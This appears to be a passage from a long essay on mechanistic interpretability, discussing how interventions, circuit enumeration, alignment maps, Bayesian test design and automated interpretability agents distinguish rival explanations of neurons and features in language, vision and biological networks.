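Paulo and colleagues proposed a different score, based on text that the subject model writes with the feature amplified. The score is how much more probable a language model rates the description after reading that text than after reading ordinary text. For features at a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, this score had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing, so some features that look meaningless from their inputs have clear effects. One made the model write about reputation but had no simple pattern of inputs. It was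 active wherever the next word was likely to concern reputation, and such places are much harder to recognise from the preceding text. Descriptions of trained features scored higher than both shuffled descriptions and descriptions of random features. At early layers the scores were low for nearly everything, perhaps because so much processing separates those features from the output.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that steering worked two to three times better after they discarded features that scored low for their effect on output. Steering with the remaining features matched methods that learn from labelled examples.

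### A tie that interventions break, and one they don't

Activity in the neuron that responds to full stops might mean "the next word needs a capital" or "add one to the sentence count". To test which, a researcher can raise the neuron's activation in the middle of a sentence, check whether a capital becomes more likely, and ask the model at the end of the passage how many sentences it has read.

| Effect of raising the activation | Best explanation |
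|---|---|
| a capital becomes likelier, the count stays the same | the next word needs a capital |
| the count rises, a capital becomes no likelier | add one to the sentence count |
| both | a sentence has ended, with several uses |
| neither | undecided, since the effect may need other neurons |

Suppose that raising the neuron's activation makes the model predict a capital in 60 of 100 passages, up from 3, but increases its count in only 2, no more than raising a random neuron does. That would favour the first explanation. Lowering the activation at real full stops should then make capitals less likely, which would confirm that the network normally relies on this neuron to predict them. But the researcher has to know about both effects in advance. Paulo and colleagues' test generated at most eight new tokens, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test at most 25, so both would probably miss a count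 that affects the output only when someone asks for it.

Suppose the two explanations are "full stops" and "ends of sentences", and the neuron is also active at the full stop after "approx", where the model then wrongly predicts a capital. On Neander's approach, the neuron correctly represents a full stop, and the error lies in later layers, which treat every full stop as the end of a sentence. On Millikan's, the neuron represents the end of a sentence, so it misrepresents this full stop. The two approaches don't differ over when the neuron is active, what its activity does, or what happens when its activation is raised or lowered, just as Neander and Millikan agree about everything the frog does with the pellet.

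Further training wouldn't decide between them. If we added abbreviations to the training text, each wrongly predicted capital would change both the neuron's incoming weights and the weights that later layers apply to its output. The first change would make the neuron less active after "approx", and the second would reduce the effect of its activity. Since training would change both, the correction wouldn't show which was at fault. An engineer can fix the error in either place, so the answer has little practical importance. But it matters to the claim that the neuron has one definite meaning, because that claim now depends on which theory of function we choose.

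### States the network never enters

An intervention may also create a situation that never occurs in normal operation. Anthropic's researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows what the feature can do at extreme strength, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does when someone mentions San Francisco.

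The formula for vocabulary projection shows what goes wrong. Let $x$ be the model's internal state just before the final rescaling, and add the feature's direction $v$ with strength $c$. Rescaling removes overall size, so

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x+cv)=\mathrm{LayerNorm}\!\left(\tfrac{x}{c}+v\right)\longrightarrow\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

as $c$ grows. The prompt's contribution disappears, and the model promotes the same tokens whatever it has read. The war feature would then produce "war" after any words at all, hiding its connection with trade and bidding. Paulo and colleagues make a similar point, that a strong enough intervention is trivially easy to describe. They and Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore compare interventions that change the next-token probabilities by a fixed amount. This makes the comparison fairer, but even a moderate change may produce a state that no text would.

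Setting an activation to zero or to its average has the same problem if the unit seldom takes that value in context. Swapping in a value from another prompt, as Huang and colleagues did, uses a value that does occur, but the resulting combination of activations may still be new. If two neurons are active on exactly the same inputs, finding out which one produces an effect requires swapping one without the other, which puts the network in a state it would never otherwise enter. Swapping both keeps the network closer to its normal states but can't separate their effects.

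## Small networks whose every explanation can be listed

When explanations of a large model are tied, more inputs or more interventions might break the tie. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that further tests are unlikely to do so. Each network computes a logic gate such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Apart from some random noise, there are only four possible inputs, so undersampling can't explain a tie. The researchers listed candidate explanations by computer and counted how many met the field's usual standards. Almost every network with any valid explanation had more than one.

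### Two ways to search

An explanation here covers a whole computation. It consists of an algorithm, such as "compute OR and NAND, then combine them with AND", and a mapping from its steps to neurons. Researchers usually look for such explanations in one of two ways.

In the circuit-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues deleted the network's neurons and connections in every combination and kept each remaining part, or *circuit*, that still computed XOR perfectly by itself. They then worked through each circuit layer by layer and tried to label every neuron with a logic gate. They accepted a label if some cut-off between low and high activations made the neuron's values match the gate's outputs.

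The algorithm-first strategy begins with a list of formulas for XOR. For each formula, the researchers assigned its intermediate results to neurons and tested the assignment with interchange interventions, the swaps of activations between inputs described earlier. An assignment passed only if the network's output matched the algorithm's prediction after every swap, which is an *interchange intervention accuracy* of 1.

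| Networks | Circuit-first | Algorithm-first |
|---|---|---|
| main XOR example | 85 circuits, 45,543 labellings | 159 mappings for the two algorithms tested |
| another XOR network of the same size | 59 circuits, 114,230 labellings | 12 mappings, for 4 of 56 formulas |
| median, two neurons per hidden layer | 38 explanations | 8 mappings |
| median, five neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 explanations | 3,700 mappings |

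The medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm-first mapping. The numbers fell as networks had to compute more gates at once, but stopped falling at about four gates.

### Where the rivals come from

Some of these explanations differ only in what they call high and low. Take a unit whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high:

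| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

If high means 1, the unit computes AND. If low means 1 at both inputs and at the output, the same unit computes OR, because the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. In symbols, $\neg(\neg a\wedge\neg b)=a\vee b$.

The task settles what the network's own inputs and outputs mean, but not the values in between. We can therefore exchange the labels on the middle neurons of an XOR network and adjust the last gate to compensate:

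$$(a\vee b)\wedge\neg(a\wedge b)\;=\;\neg\big(\neg(a\vee b)\vee(a\wedge b)\big)$$

In their circuit-first search, Méloux and colleagues excluded such variants by always reading the higher activations as 1. But their algorithm-first results for the second network include both sides of this equation as separate formulas, mapped to the same pairs of neurons. The other two successful formulas are related the same way, so the twelve mappings amount to six. The two readings of each pair give the same results for every input and every swap, like Davidson's Fahrenheit and Celsius.

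Another kind of rival explanation comes from the choice of cut-off between low and high activation. In one circuit with 24 labellings, a first-layer neuron counts as NAND with a cut-off of −0.003 and as NOR with a cut-off of 0.321. Both labels fit because the neuron has three activation levels, which fall as more inputs are 1. "How many inputs are 1" would describe the neuron better than either gate, but the search allowed only two values per neuron.

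Other labellings in that circuit differ over a case that never arises. A second-layer neuron receives the results of NAND and NOR, and we can label it either "OR of the two" or "a copy of the first". These disagree only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which would require both original inputs to be 1 and both to be 0. The labels are coextensive on everything the network does when left alone. A swap can create the missing combination, though, by taking one neuron's value from one input and the other's from another. The circuit-first search didn't require swaps, which is probably one reason it found 114,230 explanations where the algorithm-first search found twelve. (The algorithm-first search also tried fewer kinds of gate.)

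So the largest counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Still, merging relabelled variants left six mappings in the second network, because either of two neurons could carry the OR and one formula includes a redundant step. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in different neurons as a conflict, which is reasonable if the explanation is supposed to tell an engineer which neuron to change.

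### Interchangeable parts in language models

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. Yavuz asked the model two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. He gave the 12 neurons the activations they have when the question asks only for the main character, and in most cases the model then preferred "Simba". He repeated this for every subset of the 12.

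A few neurons were often enough to change the model's answer. In three small models, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 of the questions where the full group did. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model had only a modest preference for the right answer, but in 4 of 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between modest and strong after seeing some of the results, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it makes sense, because when a smaller effect is enough to change the answer, more groups of neurons can produce it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a related result for large networks. Very different sets of connections can add up to nearly the same total, and the answer stays the same as long as the total stays within a margin.

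### Maps that do the work themselves

In these studies, particular neurons had to carry each step of an algorithm. Networks often spread a value over a whole layer, so many researchers instead transform the layer's activations with a reversible *alignment map*, swap values in the transformed version, and transform back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task will match almost any network that performs the task.

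A tiny case shows how. Suppose a network's hidden layer simply copies its inputs $a$ and $b$, and its last layer computes $a\oplus b$, the XOR of the two. Someone claims that the hidden layer has already computed the XOR and the last layer only passes it on. The map

$$\phi(a,b)=(a\oplus b,\;b)$$

is reversible, and its first coordinate is the XOR, as claimed. Now swap in a value $s$ for that coordinate from another input. Transforming back gives the hidden state $(s\oplus b,\;b)$, so the network's output is

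$$(s\oplus b)\oplus b=s$$

This matches the false claim's prediction for every possible swap. The claim passes because the map, not the hidden layer, computes the XOR.

The general theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has, for each possible output, some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
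- The network performs the task correctly, so it has the same outputs as the algorithm.

The theorem also covers only swaps of values that real inputs can produce. Sutter and colleagues argue that language models come close enough to meeting the conditions, though rounding and limits on the last layer could mean the second and third conditions don't hold.

In practice the last condition was unnecessary. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia models for the task of working out who receives something in a sentence about two people. With these maps, an algorithm for the task perfectly matched models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in the maps' training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the map can be learned from a limited sample.

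Putnam's permutation argument also relies on a one-to-one exchange with compensating changes elsewhere. His exchange changes what words refer to but not the structure of sentences, whereas a flexible map can change the steps of the computation. His exchange also extends to any new sentence, so none would expose it, whereas a list of new names exposed the learned maps.

Another of Putnam's arguments is closer to the theorem. He and John Searle argued that, on a naive account of computation, a physical system can trivially implement a program, as recounted in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). Many philosophers assumed that requiring the right causal relations would be enough to fix the account. The copied-input example meets that requirement under every swap, so something must also limit the maps.

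### What could justify linear maps

Most researchers restrict themselves to linear maps, which only rotate the activations. This rule excludes the map in the example because no weighted sum gives the XOR, as with the grue neuron. The rule limits which interpretations are allowed, as naturalness does for Lewis.

The best reason for the rule is that the next layer can use a linearly stored value at once, which is also what favoured "grue" over "green" in that network. If extracting a value takes further computation, the network still has to do it. This reason isn't decisive, because a network with several more layers can extract a value stored in a more complicated way. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in a sequence in the vector's size, and no linear map can separate identity from position.

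Some evidence also comes from training. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps were nearly perfect from the start. The researchers are inclined to take this as support for linear maps but admit that they can't justify doing so formally. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough to find a sensible algorithm in a network trained to compare pairs of objects. They know of no variable that a trained large language model stores non-linearly, but researchers mostly look for linear codes and so would be slow to find one.

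Even a well-justified restriction would leave competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues allowed no rotations, which is stricter than allowing linear maps, and still found many explanations for most networks.

### Living with several explanations

One response is to accept any explanation that predicts and controls the network well enough. Méloux and colleagues take this seriously, and for relabelled gates it seems plainly right. Accepting either explanation is riskier for the neuron that might be "OR" or "a copy of the first", because an engineer who edits an earlier layer could create the combination of inputs on which the two explanations differ. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object more generally that success on a set of tests supports conclusions about other cases only if it rules out explanations that would pass the tests but fail in those cases. They point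 to steering and probing methods that worked well until the inputs changed.

Méloux and colleagues also consider stricter criteria for explanations. They doubt that simplicity alone can single one out, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one extra node. It would be better to require that any part an explanation leaves out have no effect on the behaviour. Several independent tests would be better still, though no test based on the network's behaviour could distinguish AND from OR in the relabelling example.

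Alternatively, many of the rival explanations may be one explanation described in too much detail. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Explanations that differ only in how they label the gates pass this test if the labels can be assigned freely. To compare two networks without interpreting either, Sun and Toneva make variants of each by changing parts that don't affect the task. They then check whether a network's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 0 if the network's own variants are always the closer match and 1 if they are closer only half the time, as chance would predict.

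They tried this on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. There were six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflects degrees of similarity, but someone still has to decide whether two ways of sorting count as one explanation or two. Sun and Toneva conclude that equivalence makes sense only relative to a chosen level of abstraction. Their comparison of representations also allows only linear transformations, so it depends on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues couldn't justify.

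Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites research that followed Pythia models through training and found that individual components changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its rival circuits for the same behaviour were not functionally interchangeable, so treating them as one explanation would hide important differences.

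Joshi and colleagues want researchers to claim only what the evidence identifies. They give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised. Without a magnet, researchers can report only that the filings belong to the same *equivalence class*, the set of possibilities that the available tests can't tell apart. Similarly, if a neuron could be NAND or NOR, they can report that its activation falls as more inputs are 1. This resembles Lewis's suggestion that we credit Karl only with what the best interpretations agree on. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence.

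This response seems the soundest, and it is compatible with the others. It is hard to apply because a researcher has to know which explanations the tests leave open. Méloux and colleagues could list them for their small networks, but for a language model, researchers can list only the ones that somebody has thought of.

### From circuits to single neurons

The huge counts don't apply to descriptions of single neurons. They come mostly from multiplying the choices for each neuron. If each of ten neurons has two acceptable labels and the choices are independent, the circuit has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, explanations. In the circuit with 24 labellings, each first-layer neuron had only two possible labels. Someone describing a single neuron also doesn't have to choose where the computation happens. Swapping high and low activation doesn't add a competing description either, because high activation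 already means that the description applies.

The cut-off problem does carry over. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, "the Golden Gate Bridge" fits better at a high cut-off and "bridges" at a low one. Detection depends on such a cut-off, whereas simulation can give a high score to a description that mentions both. Coextension also carries over when two descriptions differ only on combinations that never occur in ordinary text.

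Flexible maps don't undermine the description of an ordinary neuron, because the network itself computes the neuron's activation. But a feature is defined by an autoencoder, which is itself a learned map. Joshi and colleagues give the example of one feature for speech and another for music. A second autoencoder, with two features that each mix speech and music, could rebuild the activations equally well. Favoring few active features excludes many such mixtures, but it doesn't guarantee that only one set of features remains. An explanation can therefore describe a feature's activity accurately without showing that the language model itself has a separate part for speech.

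## Experiments designed to separate rival explanations

A researcher with two rival explanations can often write inputs for which they predict different activity, even without a full list of possible explanations. Suppose a unit is active on news about Canadian winters, and the rivals are "Canada" and "cold places".

| Text | Prediction from "Canada" | Prediction from "cold places" |
|---|---|---|
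| a blizzard in Winnipeg | active | active |
| a heatwave in Toronto | active | inactive |
| a winter in Siberia | inactive | active |

Write $E_1$ and $E_2$ for the explanations and $r$ for the result of a test. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(E_1\mid r)}{P(E_2\mid r)}=\frac{P(r\mid E_1)}{P(r\mid E_2)}\times\frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)}$$

The last fraction is the odds before the test, and the fraction before it is the *likelihood ratio*. Both explanations predict activity on the blizzard. If they give it the same probability, the ratio is 1 whether or not the unit activates, and testing more examples like it would not change the odds.

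The other two texts are *dividing inputs*, on which the rivals predict different results. Suppose that predictions from the true explanation are right 90 per cent of the time. Activity on the Toronto heatwave text then has a probability of 0.9 under "Canada" and 0.1 under "cold places", so observing it shifts the odds towards "Canada" by a factor of 9. Inactivity on the Siberian winter text shifts them by the same factor. A third dividing input, perhaps about a July festival in Montreal, could bring the total shift to $9^3$, or 729. If the odds were even at the start, "cold places" would then have a probability of 0.14 per cent. A random sample might need thousands of excerpts to include one such text.

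Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the errors are independent. Suppose the three texts, all written by a language model, are about Canadian summers and compare the heat with the usual winters. A unit that responds to cold places might then be active on all three for the same reason. If, under either explanation, half of the 10 per cent error rate comes from causes that affect all three texts, three favourable results shift the odds by only about 16 to 1. If the whole error rate comes from such causes, three results shift the odds no more than one does.

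The true explanation may also be a third one, such as "North America", which makes the same predictions as "Canada" on the Toronto, Siberia and Montreal texts. If "Canada" and "cold places" each started with a probability of 45 per cent and "North America" with 10 per cent, "Canada" would end at 82 per cent, but its odds against "North America" would still be 4.5 to 1. A text about a heatwave in Texas would separate "Canada" from "North America".

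Sometimes the results show that both rivals are wrong. If the unit is active on both Toronto and Siberia, the two ratios cancel and the odds are even again. But that pair of results had a probability of only 0.09 under each explanation, while "weather reports" would have predicted both. Experimenters can catch this by checking how well each explanation predicted the results, as well as which one did better.

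### Monkey neurons described in words

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tested explanations of biological neurons by making new inputs from the explanations. They studied 438 neurons in macaque V1, an early stage of the visual cortex, and 205 in V4, a later one. Their experiments used a *digital twin*, a network trained on recordings from these neurons to predict how each would respond to any picture.

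For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and kept the 15 with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. They used the lowest only for neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro described each of these photographs in detail, then used only the descriptions to write a hypothesis about what excites and suppresses the neuron.

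To test a hypothesis, the researchers had Gemini turn it into several prompts, which the image generator Imagen 4.0 used to make new pictures. The descriptions specified position and size poorly, so the researchers rotated, resized and shifted each picture to get the most extreme response from the neuron. They did the same with random photographs for comparison. The table gives the percentage of neurons whose best picture passed a threshold set by that neuron's responses to natural photographs.

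| Hypothesis | Threshold | Generated pictures | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, what excites | top 5% | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4, what excites | top 1% | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4, what suppresses | bottom 5% | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V1, what excites | top 5% | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1, what suppresses | bottom 5% | 56.6 | 23.5 |

The V1 hypotheses included edges at particular angles and fine or coarse patterns, features that decades of recordings had already linked to V1. It is unclear why suppression in V1 was so hard to describe. Lad and colleagues suggest that there may be many different ways to suppress such a neuron, or that words and image generators are too imprecise for such simple visual properties.

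No monkey saw the new pictures, although earlier work checked similar twins against live responses, which is some reassurance. The study also left out neurons that the twin predicted badly, which were 16 per cent of those recorded in V1 and 48 per cent in V4. Gemini, Imagen and the V4 twin all learned from similar pictures, so a shared bias could make a hypothesis look right when it doesn't describe the neuron. Random photographs go through the same twin, so this bias can't explain the whole gap, but the hypotheses might still fail on unusual images.

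Beating random photographs, like beating a shuffled explanation, gives little reason to prefer a hypothesis to a close rival. One V4 neuron apparently prefers eyes, and the pictures generated for it showed round, glossy forms with bright highlights, set in skin-like textures. "Eyes" and "shiny dark balls" both predict a strong response to such pictures. A picture of a black marble on gravel or a pencil sketch of an eye with no shine would distinguish the two hypotheses. Researchers could test both images on the twin in moments.

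Counting only the best picture also favours broad explanations. If the explanation "animal faces" produced a suitable eye in one picture out of five, a set of ten pictures would include at least one suitable eye 89 per cent of the time.

### Systems that test their own explanations

Lad and colleagues' system never revises a hypothesis after writing it. MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues built in 2024, revises its hypotheses about units in image models as it goes. Atkinson and Feucht write that GPT-4V, as used in MAIA, could look up a unit's most activating images, generate new ones and edit existing ones. Editing is especially useful for separating rival explanations because it can, for example, remove a dog's collar and leave the dog, to test which of the two the unit responds to.

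The evaluation of MAIA tested each explanation on images suggested by its rivals, a good feature that later work often lacks. It compared three explanations of each unit, written by MAIA, an older one-step method and a person. GPT-4 wrote 14 image prompts from each explanation. Another copy of GPT-4 then used each explanation to choose, from all 42 prompts, the seven most likely to activate the unit and the seven least likely. On artificial neurons with known labels, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to the older method's and slightly preferred them to people's. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version of the design that must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

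*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed procedure instead of an agent. It keeps only neurons whose strongest activations are far above their typical ones, sorts each neuron's top 20 images into groups, and matches each group with phrases from a list. An image generator then draws pictures from each phrase. The *activation rate* is the share of those pictures that activate the neuron as strongly as its top 1 per cent of ordinary images do. For one neuron, the top images suggested both "small round beards", which had an activation rate of 0.26, and "curly dense coat", which had a rate of 0.98.

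On a standard image classifier, the average rate was 86.3 per cent, against 57.9 per cent for the best earlier method. But the verification step discards explanations with below-average rates, so the reported average covers only the rest. Rates of 90, 80, 40 and 30 per cent average 60 per cent, and dropping the last two raises the average to 85 per cent without improving any explanation. The average without the verification step was 72.9 per cent, which is a fairer comparison and still well above the earlier method's rate.

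For language models, *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5 propose four explanations of a feature, write sentences to test them, and accept, reject or revise each after seeing the activations. The usual one-step method had explained one feature as English contractions ending in "n't". Sentences with "won't" and "don't" produced no activation, and the explanation became "can't".

Han and colleagues report two scores for 120 features from three models. New sentences that GPT-5 wrote from the agent's explanations strongly activated the feature 59 per cent of the time on average, compared with 30 per cent for one-step explanations. The correlation between predicted and true activations on existing text rose much less, from 0.64 with one-step explanations to 0.71 with the agent's. Existing excerpts probably contain few cases like "won't" that would show an explanation is too broad. *NeuronScope*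 also revises explanations, but only to raise that correlation, which doesn't specifically require finding such cases.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* describes a system that tests each explanation on twelve texts that should activate the feature and twelve similar ones that should not. After up to four rounds, a revised explanation ranked above the original for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates are below or only slightly above chance, since a random ranking of four revised explanations and one original would put a revised one first 80 per cent of the time.

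If very different explanations get similar scores, the system labels the feature polysemantic. That may be right, but the scores can also be similar because the texts didn't distinguish between the explanations. Each explanation is tested on its own texts, so "Canada" and "cold places" could both score well without being tested on the same text about a Canadian heatwave, which would fit only "Canada".

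In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether certain features represent reasoning or merely respond to phrases common in worked solutions, using inputs for which the two explanations predict different activity. For each model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary text. Inserting a few of a feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text raised the activity of 45 to 90 per cent of the features in each set, counting small effects. The researchers then used Gemini 3 Pro to test 248 of the remaining features. It wrote ordinary text containing suspect phrases, such as "Let's break down", and reworded real reasoning to avoid them. None of the 248 qualified as a reasoning feature.

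This is good evidence that none of these features detects reasoning exactly. But Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three failures of each kind, and a feature that tracked reasoning on 90 per cent of texts might also fail this test. To show that the phrases explain a feature better, Ma and colleagues would need to count the mistakes each explanation makes on the same texts.

### Units with a known function

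*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests descriptions of more than 2,000 functions that the researchers wrote themselves, so there are correct answers to check against. The functions include arithmetic, string operations and artificial neurons. To make each neuron, the researchers told the language model Vicuna-13B to judge how closely a word relates to a concept. GPT-4 could try any input before describing a function, but it failed to describe 48 per cent of them adequately.

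One neuron's concept was road transport. GPT-4 tested "car", "bus" and "motorcycle", which all scored above 0.95, and "boat", "airplane" and "helicopter", which scored almost zero. It concluded that the neuron responds to ground transportation vehicles. But it had also tested "train", which scored only 0.13. Trains are ground transportation but not road transport, so GPT-4 overlooked a result that favored the narrower explanation. Road transport isn't a perfect answer either, since "bicycle" scored only 0.41. It is the concept the researchers gave Vicuna in its instructions, and it doesn't exactly describe what Vicuna does.

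The string functions give some idea of how often a high-scoring explanation is right. GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82 when a judge used them to pick the matching example out of three. The other two examples came from different functions, so a rough description could be enough. When GPT-4 wrote code to reproduce the function on ten test strings, it succeeded only 23 per cent of the time. Bad coding may explain some of that gap, but a description can pass the easier test without being exact.

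A good starting guess also mattered. On the artificial neurons, GPT-4's score rose from 0.56 to 0.89 when Schwettmann and colleagues first gave it a few example words. Without them, it tended to begin with words like "apple" and "dog", which help little in finding a neuron for arachnids.

Models are much better than they were in 2023, but a newer benchmark shows that they still misread results. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the feature that best matches a given concept among 131,072 in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers compared each choice with a feature experts had picked. For separating the concept from similar texts, the best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 and the expert features scored 98.9.

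While searching for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate with an activation of 33 on sentences about cats. It then tested "Copycat killer", which scored 44, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 25. Claude rejected the candidate because it was detecting the letters "cat". But in one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude chose one that was more active on Claude's own English test sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese original (3.8). Another agent, GLM-5.2, was searching for a clinical symptoms feature and chose one with an activation of 70 on a medical history without symptoms, which the agent dismissed as negligible.

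Expert answers are not always reliable either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, and compared its explanations with published ones. Published work described one head as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts that token got the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. The agent's underlying model also seemed to have memorised at least one of the published analyses, so agreeing with the experts didn't always mean the agent had worked out the answer. Overall, the agent did about as well as a model that saw a fixed set of results and ran no experiments.

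### Rivals that agree on every input

Inputs that separate rival explanations solve the problem of undersampling only if someone can make them. Image generators are bad at drawing lines at precise angles, so two explanations of a V1 neuron that differ by a few degrees might score the same in a study like Lad and colleagues'. A simple drawing program could produce the images needed to tell them apart.

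Other rival explanations apply to exactly the same inputs, so no picture or text can separate them. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that the concept with the best score on a test set has close to the best true score among the candidates, within a margin that depends on the scoring method and the number of candidates. This guarantee protects against unlucky samples, but it can't separate these rivals.

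If two explanations $E_1$ and $E_2$ give every possible result $r$ of every test the same probability, so that $P(r\mid E_1)=P(r\mid E_2)$, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. Someone who starts out favouring "rivers" over "momentary stages of rivers" by 1,000 to 1 will still favour it by 1,000 to 1 after testing the unit on a million texts. Lewis's preference for natural properties could justify those starting odds, but no result from the unit could.
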